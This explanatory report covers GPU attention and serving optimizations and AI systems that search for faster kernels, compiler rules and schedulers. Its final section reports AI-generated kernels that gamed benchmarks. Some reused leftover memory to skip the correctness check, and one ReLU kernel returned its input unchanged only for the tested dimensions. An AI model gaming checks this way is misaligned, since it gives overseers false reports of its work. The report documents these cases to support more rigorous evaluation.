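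None of this makes the model more capable. Each user gets the same answer as before, and a company could have served the extra users by renting more GPUs. PagedAttention also doesn't lengthen the longest possible conversation much, because the cache for the 100,000-token novel still takes 82 gigabytes. vLLM became one of the most widely used open-source serving programs, and others adopted paging too.

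### Mamba's scan

Mamba is a closer parallel to FlashAttention, and Tri Dao worked on both. He introduced Mamba in 2023 with Albert Gu, who had led the work on S4. Like S4, Mamba reads a sequence while keeping a summary of fixed size. S4 applies the same matrices to every token, so it can't retain some tokens and ignore others based on their content. Mamba calculates some of these matrices from the current token, which makes this selection possible.

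The change rules out the convolution that makes S4 quick to train, because the convolution works only if the matrices are the same for every token. A program can still process the tokens in parallel with a method called a scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. But Mamba's state holds 16 numbers for every number in the output, so a simple program that wrote out the state after each token would move about 16 times as much data as the output contains.

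Gu and Dao's kernel avoids this with the same two tricks as FlashAttention. It keeps the states in on-chip memory and recomputes them for the backward pass.

The missing piece was a fast implementation. A laboratory with enough money could have trained a Mamba model with slow code, but few would have paid for a large run of an untested architecture when the code was many times slower than necessary. The kernel let Gu and Dao show that a Mamba model could compete with Transformers of similar size on language.

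The kernel was nearly necessary for that result, but the result was new only among models with a fixed-size state. Transformers could already write fluent text and pick out relevant tokens from a long input. On Path-X, by contrast, S4 had the ability before Transformers did. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, there is also limited evidence that Mamba can retrieve precise details. Mamba did not replace attention. Its developers have since produced Mamba-3, and others have combined Mamba layers with attention layers, as AI21 did in its 2024 Jamba model.

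### FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4

FlashAttention's successors kept its memory saving and concentrated on using more of the chip's arithmetic rate. Each had a different Nvidia GPU as its main target:

| | Chip | Speed-up of attention | Highest utilization | Speed-up of a whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 1.7–3.0× over FlashAttention | 73% | up to 1.3× over FlashAttention |
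| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 1.5–2.0× over FlashAttention-2 (forward pass) | 75% | not reported |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | up to 1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 and 2.7× over Triton | 71% | not reported |

Triton is a programming language for GPU kernels. The last speed-up is hard to compare with the others because it uses different baselines.

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) found that the original FlashAttention often left processors idle. That version gave each attention head of each text to one processor, so a model with 16 heads processing a single long text would occupy only 16 of the A100's 108 processors. FlashAttention-2 also divides the work along the length of the text, and it does less arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, where each operation takes an A100 about 16 times as long as one inside them.

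FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of attention compared with FlashAttention, but the gain for a whole training run was smaller and depended on text length. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, switching to the second version raised the speed per GPU by 4% at 2,000 tokens (from 189 to 196 trillion operations a second) and by 29% at 8,000 tokens (from 170 to 220 trillion).

Dao concluded that developers could now train with a context of 16,000 tokens for what 8,000 used to cost. This roughly holds for a fixed amount of training text, because doubling the length of the texts halves their number, so the total computation for attention only doubles. By Dao's formula for counting operations, the small model's training would cost about 7% more than before if the speed stayed at 220 trillion operations per second. But models with longer contexts were already on the market, and Dao mentions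 GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens, MosaicML's MPT with 65,000 and Anthropic's Claude with 100,000.

FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% utilization on the H100. Dao had expected the chip's new instructions to make it another 1.5 to 2 times faster, and a year later *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) achieved almost exactly that speedup. Its kernel uses the H100's ability to fetch data, multiply matrices and compute the softmax at the same time. An 8-bit version reaches nearly 1.2 quadrillion operations a second, though Shah and colleagues did not determine how 8-bit attention would affect large-scale training.

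Because the B200 is no faster than the H100 at exponentials, attention needed another redesign. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated that for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers per vector, the matrix multiplications take 1,024 clock cycles and the exponentials in the softmax also take 1,024. Zadouri and colleagues used three main methods to deal with this in the forward pass:

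- **Exponentials in software.** Each processor has special circuits for exponentials, but only enough for 16 per cycle. FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25% of them on the general arithmetic circuits instead. It splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which only requires changing the number's exponent bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a short polynomial. The polynomial's error is at most about 0.009%, far less than the 0.39% that rounding to 16 bits can introduce.
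- **Fewer rescaling steps.** Earlier versions corrected the partial output whenever they found a larger score. FlashAttention-4 does so only if the correction factor would exceed 256. In the earlier example, where a query's largest score rose from 4 to 6, the factor is *e*², or about 7.4, so the new kernel would skip the correction. The output and the sum of exponentials then keep the same outdated scale, which cancels out in the final division.
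- **Asynchronous pipelines.** The kernel works on two blocks of queries at once. While the matrix units multiply for one block, other circuits compute the softmax for the other, and then they swap. A separate group of threads handles the remaining corrections, so the softmax doesn't have to wait for them.

On-chip memory traffic is the bottleneck in the backward pass, and the kernel reduces it by letting pairs of processors share the data they load.

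FlashAttention-4's lead was brief. According to the *FlashAttention-4* blog post, Nvidia adopted many of its techniques, and the latest version of cuDNN performs about as well. Hardware has improved too, with the B300 computing exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Other programmers have built on the same design. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a kernel that fixes the scale after the first block of keys and recomputes only the blocks that fail a numerical check.

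None of the three papers demonstrates a new ability. Their experiments measure speed and numerical error, not whether a model can do a task. All three open by suggesting that longer contexts will make new uses possible, such as working with whole books or codebases, and Shah and colleagues close with the hope that faster attention "will unlock new applications in long-context tasks". There is also little speed left to gain on these chips, because attention already runs at 71 to 75% utilization and even a perfect kernel could make it at most 1.4 times faster.

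### The cases compared

| Case | Main limit | Would more hardware have done the same? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's GPU code (2012) | time | probably, within a year or two | large jump in image recognition, plausibly a crossing |
| ZeRO (2019) | memory | yes, with model parallelism | larger models became easier to train |
| FlashAttention (2022) | memory | for Path-X yes; for long contexts only at much higher cost | no clear crossing on Path-X, but much cheaper long contexts |
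| PagedAttention (2023) | money | yes | more users per GPU |
| Mamba's scan (2023) | missing implementation | in principle, but few would have paid | a practical new architecture, with abilities Transformers already had |
| FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4 (from 2023) | time and money | yes | faster attention, no new ability reported |

The optimizations that mattered most removed a limit that had kept people from trying something at all. The size of a speed-up was a poor predictor of its importance. FlashAttention-3 made attention up to twice as fast but changed little about what developers could attempt, while ZeRO changed a great deal without making the arithmetic any faster. Even after an optimization removed a limit, new abilities still depended on other people having the right data, model or training method ready.

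### Efficiency gains that nobody remembers

We can't estimate a success rate from these cases, because most were chosen for being famous, and efficiency gains that unlock nothing rarely become famous. For example, Dao cites eight papers with methods that approximate attention to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, but wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, most large training runs still used standard attention. These methods don't count as systems optimizations here, but they were also meant to allow longer inputs.

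*Not All Attention Is Equal* gives a rough idea of how much a history of the field leaves out. Its author screened about 1,123 papers, included 63 and chose 21 methods to score. These counts can't be used as the denominator for a success rate either, because many of the papers are about interpretability or computer vision, and the author did not keep the screening records. Everyday engineering is missing altogether. For example, Reflection saved 10% of every training step by fixing its normalization kernel, and people outside the company know about it only because it appeared in a technical report.

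The FlashAttention series is a somewhat fairer sample, because later versions are included by name, regardless of what they led to. At most one of the four versions unlocked a new ability, and the evidence for that one is weak. But the sample is small, and the versions are not independent, because the first removed the memory limit and left its successors no comparable limit to remove.

There is also a bias toward undercounting. A large training run depends on dozens of optimizations, but when the model has a new ability, people usually credit its size or training data. Some of those optimizations may have been necessary for the ability without anyone having checked. For the later FlashAttention papers, for example, nobody trained two otherwise identical models on the same budget, one with the old kernel and one with the new, to see whether the second gained a new ability.

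## Which kernels, compilers and schedulers have AI systems improved?

AI systems have written attention kernels faster than FlashAttention-4, better rules for compilers, and a formula that helps place jobs in Google's data centres. The gains range from under 1% to more than fourfold, depending largely on how much work people had already put into the code. Nearly all of these optimizations improve a known design, and none removes a memory limit as FlashAttention did.

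### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a search system of the same name that Google DeepMind had built. An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier version from a database as the parent, and a few others as examples.
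2. It sends them with their scores to a language model from Google's Gemini family, which proposes edits to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small tests so that faulty versions drop out early.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score and can become a parent itself.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best ones, because a weaker program may contain an idea that helps later. To see how much the loop contributes, Novikov and colleagues also ran the system with the same starting program in every prompt. The results were worse on both test problems, which came from mathematics.

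The loop works only if a computer can do the scoring. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that computer systems suit it especially well because anyone can run a scheduler or kernel on a typical workload and time it. Engineers can also restrict the search to choices that affect speed but not correctness, such as which of several suitable machines gets a job.

In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules choose the parents and run the tests, and the model only writes edits. Newer systems leave all of this to an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a compiler and a profiler (a program that measures where the time goes). Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, write the difference as follows:

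- AlphaEvolve: new program = Generate(Sample(*P*))
- AVO: new program = Agent(*P*, *K*, *f*)

*P* stands for the earlier programs and their scores, *K* for a collection of reference documents, and *f* for the scoring function. AVO's agent decides what to read, what to change and when to test. It saves only versions that give correct results and are at least as fast as the best one so far, and it may fail many times before it saves one.

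An agent working alone for days can get stuck, for instance by alternating between a fast but wrong kernel and a correct but slow one. AVO therefore has a supervising mechanism that reviews the search when progress stops and suggests new directions. In a 24-hour test on one attention kernel, the full system reduced the running time to 18.4 microseconds, compared with 34.6 without the supervision and 18.8 without the reference documents.

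### What AlphaEvolve found at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in on-chip memory. Doubling the side of square tiles roughly halves the data the chip has to move, but tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size also depends on the shape of the matrices and on what else the kernel does. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule on half of them, and tested the result on the other half.

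The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average. Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel accounts for a small part of it. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously spent months on this kind of work. Google uses the rule in production.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention itself. Google's compiler for AI models, XLA, translates a kernel into intermediate code before producing instructions for the chip. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit this intermediate code for one widely used model running on GPUs. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The system compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

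The scheduling result concerns Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so that capacity is stranded. For every machine with room for a job, the rule that AlphaEvolve found calculates

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Among other considerations, Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity on either of two machines. On machine A it would also take half of the free memory, which gives a score of −3. On machine B it would take only a tenth of the memory, and the score is −5.8. The rule prefers A, because B would use up its processors much faster than its memory and might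 end up with memory that no job could use.

Google tested the rule in a simulator and then introduced it across all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average. The savings presumably benefit all kinds of computing rather than AI in particular.

Google DeepMind's blog post *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system in designing its TPU chips. In two days, the system helped find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

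The post also describes results from customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers and improved the model's quality. The quality improvement suggests that the changes did more than speed up the code, so this may not be a pure systems optimization. Substrate, a chip manufacturer, made its lithography software several times faster and can now run much larger simulations. This result comes closest to making something newly feasible, though for a physics simulation rather than a language model. The post doesn't describe how the companies measured these gains.

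### A week of work on attention

Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia chose a harder target for AVO, because experts had already spent months optimizing FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own cuDNN library for the B200. They used a general coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it reference documents that included the source code of FlashAttention-4. The agent worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions of its kernel.

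The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Both comparisons are for causal attention, the form most language models use, in which a token can attend only to earlier ones. For non-causal attention, the kernel was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, but any difference on shorter ones was too small to measure reliably.

The agent had tuned its kernel on sequences of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues later tested the kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, with sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. It was 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average and faster in 74 of the 80 cases, so the gains extend beyond the cases it was tuned for. But a kernel that is 3% faster can process texts only about 1.5% longer in the same time. The comparison also covers only the forward pass, while training needs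 the backward pass too.

The kernel still processes keys and values in blocks with a running softmax. The agent improved how the chip carries out this method, and Chen and colleagues analysed three of the changes.

The most useful change was to how the kernel corrects its partial output when a larger score turns up. Version 19 checked each time whether a correction was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check made the chip's threads (the parallel strands of a program) wait for one another. Version 20 always multiplies by a correction factor, which is 1 if nothing has changed. This adds a little arithmetic but avoids the wait, and it allowed a faster instruction for keeping memory operations in order. Non-causal attention became 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6%.

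The kernel handles two blocks of queries at once. Before version 30, the threads that correct the outputs waited until the matrix multiplications for both blocks had finished. In version 30, the agent made them start on the first block while the multiplications for the second were still running, which improved performance by 1.1% for non-causal attention and 0.4% for causal attention.

Version 33 redistributed registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The correcting threads had too few and were moving data to slower memory, while the softmax threads had some to spare. The kernel has eight groups of softmax threads, four of correcting threads and four others, and these groups share 2,048 units of register space:

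| | Softmax groups | Correcting groups | Other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 × 192 | 4 × 80 | 4 × 48 | 2,048 |
| After | 8 × 184 | 4 × 88 | 4 × 56 | 2,048 |

Non-causal attention gained another 2.1%, while causal attention gained nothing measurable.

The agent took about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share cached keys and values. The adapted version was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

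AVO's largest speed-up was on Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that, like Mamba, keeps a state of fixed size. After another seven-day search, AVO's kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in the open-source library Flash Linear Attention. The running time fell from 1.79 to 0.44 milliseconds for eight sequences of 4,096 tokens. On Triangle Attention, an operation from the protein-folding model AlphaFold, AVO reduced the running time of an Nvidia kernel by only about 5%. The most likely explanation is that experts had left much more room for improvement in the Gated DeltaNet kernel.

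### Agents with nothing but a goal

In *JUSTGOAL*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the machinery around an agent is still necessary. Their agent, JustGoal, received only a short prompt. It had to measure an existing kernel on a B200 and, without looking at that kernel's code, write one from scratch that was at least 1.2 times as fast. The prompt's only advice was a tip on checking numerical accuracy, and the agent had to build its own tests.

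JustGoal, using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as its main model, beat human-maintained open-source libraries on eight of ten operations. The average speed-up on those eight ranged from 1.14 times for FlashAttention-4's backward pass to 2.34 times for Gated DeltaNet. On FlashAttention-4's forward pass, JustGoal reached 0.77 times the library's speed, while AVO's kernel reached 1.18 times in the same comparison. AVO used an older model, but it searched for seven days and drew on FlashAttention-4's source code. These advantages apparently still mattered more than a better model on the most heavily optimized kernel.

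On other kernels, the results depended heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated 12 of the tasks with three Anthropic models. JustGoal's kernels averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels with Opus 4.8, 0.67 times with Opus 5 and 1.18 times with Fable 5.1. Chen and colleagues say this progress marks a "capability threshold", by which they mean AI's ability to write fast kernels, not whether those kernels give new abilities to the models that use them.

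JustGoal did best in the main tests, where each run optimized a kernel for a single input shape, such as a particular batch size and sequence length. When one run had to cover every shape in an operation's definition, the average with Fable 5.1 fell from 1.18 to 0.71 times the reference speed. A company that always runs the same model on the same input shapes could use the specialized kernels, but they could not replace a general library.

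In one recorded run, the agent's first kernel for Gated DeltaNet took 302 microseconds, compared with 125 for the reference, a kernel from a contest for AI agents. After about four hours of rewriting it in a lower-level language, the agent had cut the time to 154 microseconds and found by measurement that this design was close to the limit of on-chip memory bandwidth. It then moved the main calculation to the B200's newest matrix instructions. The first version of the new design took 235 microseconds, but after 8.9 hours in total the agent had cut that to about 96.

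Some attempts to run such a search without people have failed. In *ASK, DON'T EQUIP*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an autonomous agent with profiler summaries, documentation and a store of lessons from earlier attempts. After 62 hours it was stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. Their other system, KernelSeek, reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same tests. In that system, a person asked the agent short questions, such as whether a measured gain was only noise or whether a supposed hardware limit came from the agent's own design.

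The KernelSeek project took 162 human messages and about 11,500 tool calls by the agent. It produced one kernel that averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and another that averaged 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. On input shapes taken from real models, the second kernel was only 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. The person supplied no code, so the agent evidently had the necessary technical knowledge but often needed guidance on where to look next.

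### A thousand agents at once

The search can also run on many kernels in parallel. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe an Amazon system that ran over a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at the same time. They tested it on SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems based on 124 real models. The benchmark's score is

*S* = (*t*_b − *t*_sol) ÷ [(*t*_k − *t*_sol) + (*t*_b − *t*_sol)]

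where *t*_k is the new kernel's running time, *t*_b is that of an optimized PyTorch program, and *t*_sol is the shortest time the hardware allows. A kernel as slow as the PyTorch program gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. If the PyTorch program takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 1, a kernel that takes 2 microseconds scores 0.9.

On 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards:

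| Leaderboard | Problems | Average score | Average speed-up over the PyTorch program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.0× |
| Fused operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.6× |
| Low-precision operations | 33 | 0.910 | 9.2× |

Across all 209 problems, the average speed-up was 4.4 times. This can't be compared directly with AVO's 10.5%, because the benchmark's PyTorch programs are much easier to speed up than FlashAttention-4. The lead is also narrow, and other teams had briefly overtaken Amazon on all three leaderboards in the weeks before.

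For each problem, a controlling agent picks an earlier kernel and a direction for improving it, and other agents write and test the code. The controller may build on a slow kernel if its design looks promising. On 75 of the 235 problems, the best kernel descended from one that was at least 10% slower than the fastest at the time. In one case, a new attention design cut the speed-up from 9.7 times to 1.5 times, but kernels built on it reached 14 times two steps later and eventually 27 times. AVO saves only versions at least as fast as its best so far, so it would not have saved the slow kernel.

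Qu and colleagues conclude that the number of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does. At one point, agents were queuing for every GPU while the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while it was still compiling code on a CPU. After the team moved compiling out of the reserved time and made a few other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour with the same GPUs.

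Another experiment supports this conclusion. Given equal time, the AI controller beat a conventional search program on 35 of 38 problems. But it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and when Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. So its choices were no better on average, and it won by making more attempts. The team has not tested the limit directly by varying the number of agents. If they are right, adding agents won't speed up the search much unless there are also more chips and better tests.

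### Rules for compilers

Compilers rely on rules of thumb for the many choices where no quick method gives the best answer. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite such rules. The language model writes a rule's logic but leaves its numerical settings open, and a conventional tuning program then searches for the best values. Splitting the work this way reduced the share of unusable candidate rules from over 65% to 13%.

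The main test was inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often makes further simplifications possible, but the copies can make the program larger. The team worked on LLVM, a widely used compiler for ordinary software, and aimed to make programs smaller. After a day and a half, Magellan's rule made a Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own human-written rule did. Magellan's rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's serves more purposes.

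LLVM's rule keeps programs small mainly by inlining less. Magellan's rule readily inlines functions that the program calls only once, because the compiler can then remove both the call and the original function. Across more than ten Google programs, it reduced size by 8.79% on average, slightly more than the 8.52% from a neural network Google was already using. This is probably the saving of nearly 9% in software size that Google DeepMind mentions in its May 2026 post.

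Making programs faster was much harder. A search that began with no inlining ended 2.4% below LLVM's speed, and another with a newer Gemini model did not beat LLVM in about a week. The search beat LLVM, by 0.61%, only when the newer model continued from the older model's best rule.

Chen and colleagues also tried register allocation, which decides which values a program keeps in registers. The search ended up giving every value the same priority, and the program ran only 0.15% slower than it did with the elaborate human-written rule. Most of that rule was therefore unnecessary for this program, which may be useful to know, but the search did not make the program faster.

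Magellan's preliminary results on the XLA compiler are the most relevant to AI models. In one task, the compiler has to choose among many equivalent ways of writing a computation, and Magellan's rule lowered the estimated cost by 7% compared with human-designed rules. The other task was to split a model among several TPUs, minimizing computation and communication within a memory limit. After a week, Magellan did about as well as the top entries in a contest on the same problem. Neither result is a measured speed-up of a real model.

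### Rules for schedulers

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to 11 problems in computer systems. Its solutions beat the comparison method on nine, matched it on one and did worse on one. Some comparison methods were the best published ones, while others were simple programs the researchers wrote. Each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days researchers spent preparing the problem and its evaluator.

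One of the published methods schedules jobs with a deadline on spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60 to 90% less than usual but that the provider can take back at any time. The earlier method, Uniform Progress, takes any spot instance it can get when a job is behind schedule. But every switch to a new machine takes time, so a job may make little progress on a series of short-lived instances.

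The AI's rule tracks how stable spot instances have been recently. If they seem unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits. If the deadline is close, it pays for a regular machine. In simulations, the rule increased savings by 7% on average and by up to 16.7% for individual workloads, and jobs still met every deadline.

Another problem came from serving mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so a server has to copy the busiest ones and redistribute the experts among its GPUs as demand changes. Open-source code from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds to work out a new distribution. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds because its developers replaced a slow loop with a zigzag pattern that alternates between busy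 and quiet GPUs.

The AI's program distributes the work about as evenly as the laboratory's but runs faster. Cheng and colleagues report a fivefold speed-up in their text but a twofold one in a summary table. People had already removed about 96% of the original delay, so the AI's improvement saves at most another 16 milliseconds per redistribution.

### Tuned designs and new ideas

FlashAttention sped up an existing kernel and also used tiles and a running softmax to change how the extra memory grows with the length of the text. The optimizations found by AI fall into three groups: tuning, new rules and new algorithms. Tuning changes the sizes, order or allocation of resources in a known design. A new rule changes the basis for a choice the system already had to make. A new algorithm, like FlashAttention, gets the same result through different operations, so that its use of time, memory or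 another resource grows more slowly.

| Find | What the AI changed | Kind of find |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel (AlphaEvolve) | how to choose the size of tiles | tuning |
| Attention kernel (AVO) | synchronization, order of work, registers | tuning |
| Gated DeltaNet kernel (JustGoal) | a new implementation with newer instructions | mostly tuning |
| Borg (AlphaEvolve) | formula for ranking machines | new rule |
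| Inlining for size (Magellan) | which functions to copy | new rule |
| Spot instances (Berkeley) | when to wait for a stable machine | new rule |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices (AlphaEvolve) | number of multiplications | new algorithm |

It isn't always clear what counts as a new idea. JustGoal had to redesign its Gated DeltaNet kernel before it could use the newer instructions, and a person who did the same might well call that an idea. It would also be unfair to expect the AI to invent everything, since FlashAttention itself combined techniques published years earlier. AVO's changes resemble the work behind FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4, which was also difficult and valuable but kept the original method.

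The only new algorithm in the table came from AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found one that needs only 48, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. Applying the new method repeatedly to blocks of larger *n* × *n* matrices makes the work grow as about *n*^2.792 instead of *n*^2.807. But the method is unlikely to speed up language models, because it uses complex numbers, which take several times as much arithmetic to multiply as the real numbers in those models. Novikov and colleagues do not include it among the improvements to Google's computers that they describe.

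The scores used in these searches may partly explain why new ideas are rare. Most of the searches rewarded speed, and a kernel search usually compares running times on inputs that an existing kernel can already process. A kernel that made longer inputs possible would not score higher for it. Rabe and Staats's algorithm, for example, needed far less memory than standard attention but ran more slowly, so AVO would not have kept it. In Magellan's task of splitting a model among TPUs, memory was only a limit that solutions had to stay within. AlphaEvolve found its matrix algorithm in a search that rewarded fewer multiplications. A search that rewarded fitting longer text on a chip might likewise find something closer to FlashAttention.

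## How much of a reported speed-up is real, and how much reaches the whole system?

A search for faster kernels keeps whatever scores best, including code that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Two well-known sets of results shrank by roughly 40 to 50% under stricter tests. Even when a kernel's speed-up is real, the whole model speeds up by less, because each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. Measured gains for systems in production range from 1% for Gemini's training to about 60% for one of Meta's advertising models.

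### KernelBench and its shortcuts

Much of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. Each of its 250 main problems is a short PyTorch program, and the model has to write a faster one with the same output. A hundred problems are single operations, another hundred are chains of operations, and fifty are whole networks. The test program runs and times both versions on random inputs and compares their outputs.

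METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some problems could be answered without computation. One was to find the mean of a softmax, whose *n* outputs add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/*n*. Another was to subtract 2 from each input and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the answer was always zero. For its 2025 study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, METR removed 45 problems, including those whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero. The test allowed errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed on those problems.

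*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, notes that many of KernelBench's inputs were so small that starting a kernel took up much of the measured time.

METR tested kernels on its cleaned-up problems and 14 harder ones based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. The best original KernelBench entries for each problem averaged only 1.05 times the speed of the PyTorch programs. METR's own agent wrote up to 300 kernels per problem, often building on earlier attempts. It reached 1.81 times with three of the original models and 2.01 times when METR added a newer one. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the same models more attempts and better tools.

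METR's average speed-ups can't fall below 1, because METR kept the original program whenever every new kernel was slower. The original programs were plain PyTorch, which is much easier to beat than expert code. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints, but AVO later managed this with its own attention kernel.

### Answers left in memory

One flaw let kernels pass without doing any work. The test ran the PyTorch program first and then released the memory that held its answer. When the new kernel was allocated memory for its own output, it could get the same memory, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that wrote nothing would then pass and be extremely fast.

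Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists such kernels among the common tricks, along with programs that contain a new kernel but never call it. METR discarded one impossibly fast result, which it attributed to reused memory. *Kevin* reports that reused memory also let a kernel compute part of the output and leave the old answer in the rest.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a similar problem in public. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) described a system that at least matched PyTorch on 186 of the 250 problems. Its median speed-up on those was 1.52 times, and on a few operations it reached 50 times or more. Sakana advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, a Twitter user found that some of the kernels were bogus (Import AI, 2025). Sakana admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had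 avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in a news article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Sakana's researchers later published a more robust version of the benchmark. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they found fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and the overall speed-up on 200 problems fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. The original report's median, 1.34 times across all 250 problems, was closer to the corrected figure because a few very large values barely affect a median.

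The choice of average still matters in newer work. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on KernelBench's hundred chains of operations. The agent's ordinary average speed-up was 22.2 times, while the median was 1.7. The geometric mean, in which a kernel twice as fast cancels out one half as fast, was 2.7.

### A stricter test

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven models with a faster baseline and more varied inputs. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules but only 0.88 times under the new ones, although its kernels were still faster than PyTorch on 53% of the problems.

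Most of the drop came from changing the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which accept 32-bit numbers if the program lets the chip reduce their precision first. One line of code switches this on in PyTorch, but the usual KernelBench comparison leaves it off. A generated kernel that used these circuits could therefore look much faster than PyTorch without being better designed. On the chains of operations, switching them on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 times to 0.88 times, which is slower than PyTorch.

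The varied inputs mattered more for single operations, where they alone reduced the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 times. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed a ReLU kernel written by GPT-5.5 that had appeared 374 times faster than PyTorch. The program checked whether the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the answer was right for every standard test input. For other dimensions the program ran a real ReLU kernel, so varying only the input size would not have caught this.

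Some kernels failed for more ordinary reasons. One computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which saves a pass through the data. When those two terms are large and nearly equal, rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them. The kernel was accurate on the standard inputs, but its error reached 0.24 on inputs three times as large, which is too inaccurate to count as a systems optimization.

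Even the stricter test missed some flaws. A kernel by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to compute a loss 8.3 times faster, but it multiplied predictions by the wrong labels. The problem asked only for an average over about a billion random numbers, and the mistake barely changed that average. In another problem, GPT-5.5 had to multiply a long row of numbers and record every intermediate product. Its kernel stopped once the product was so small that it rounded to zero. The answer is correct for ordinary numbers, but the 4.3-times speed-up depends on the product shrinking this quickly. Checking the output on more inputs would not reveal this, so somebody would have to time the kernel on realistic data.

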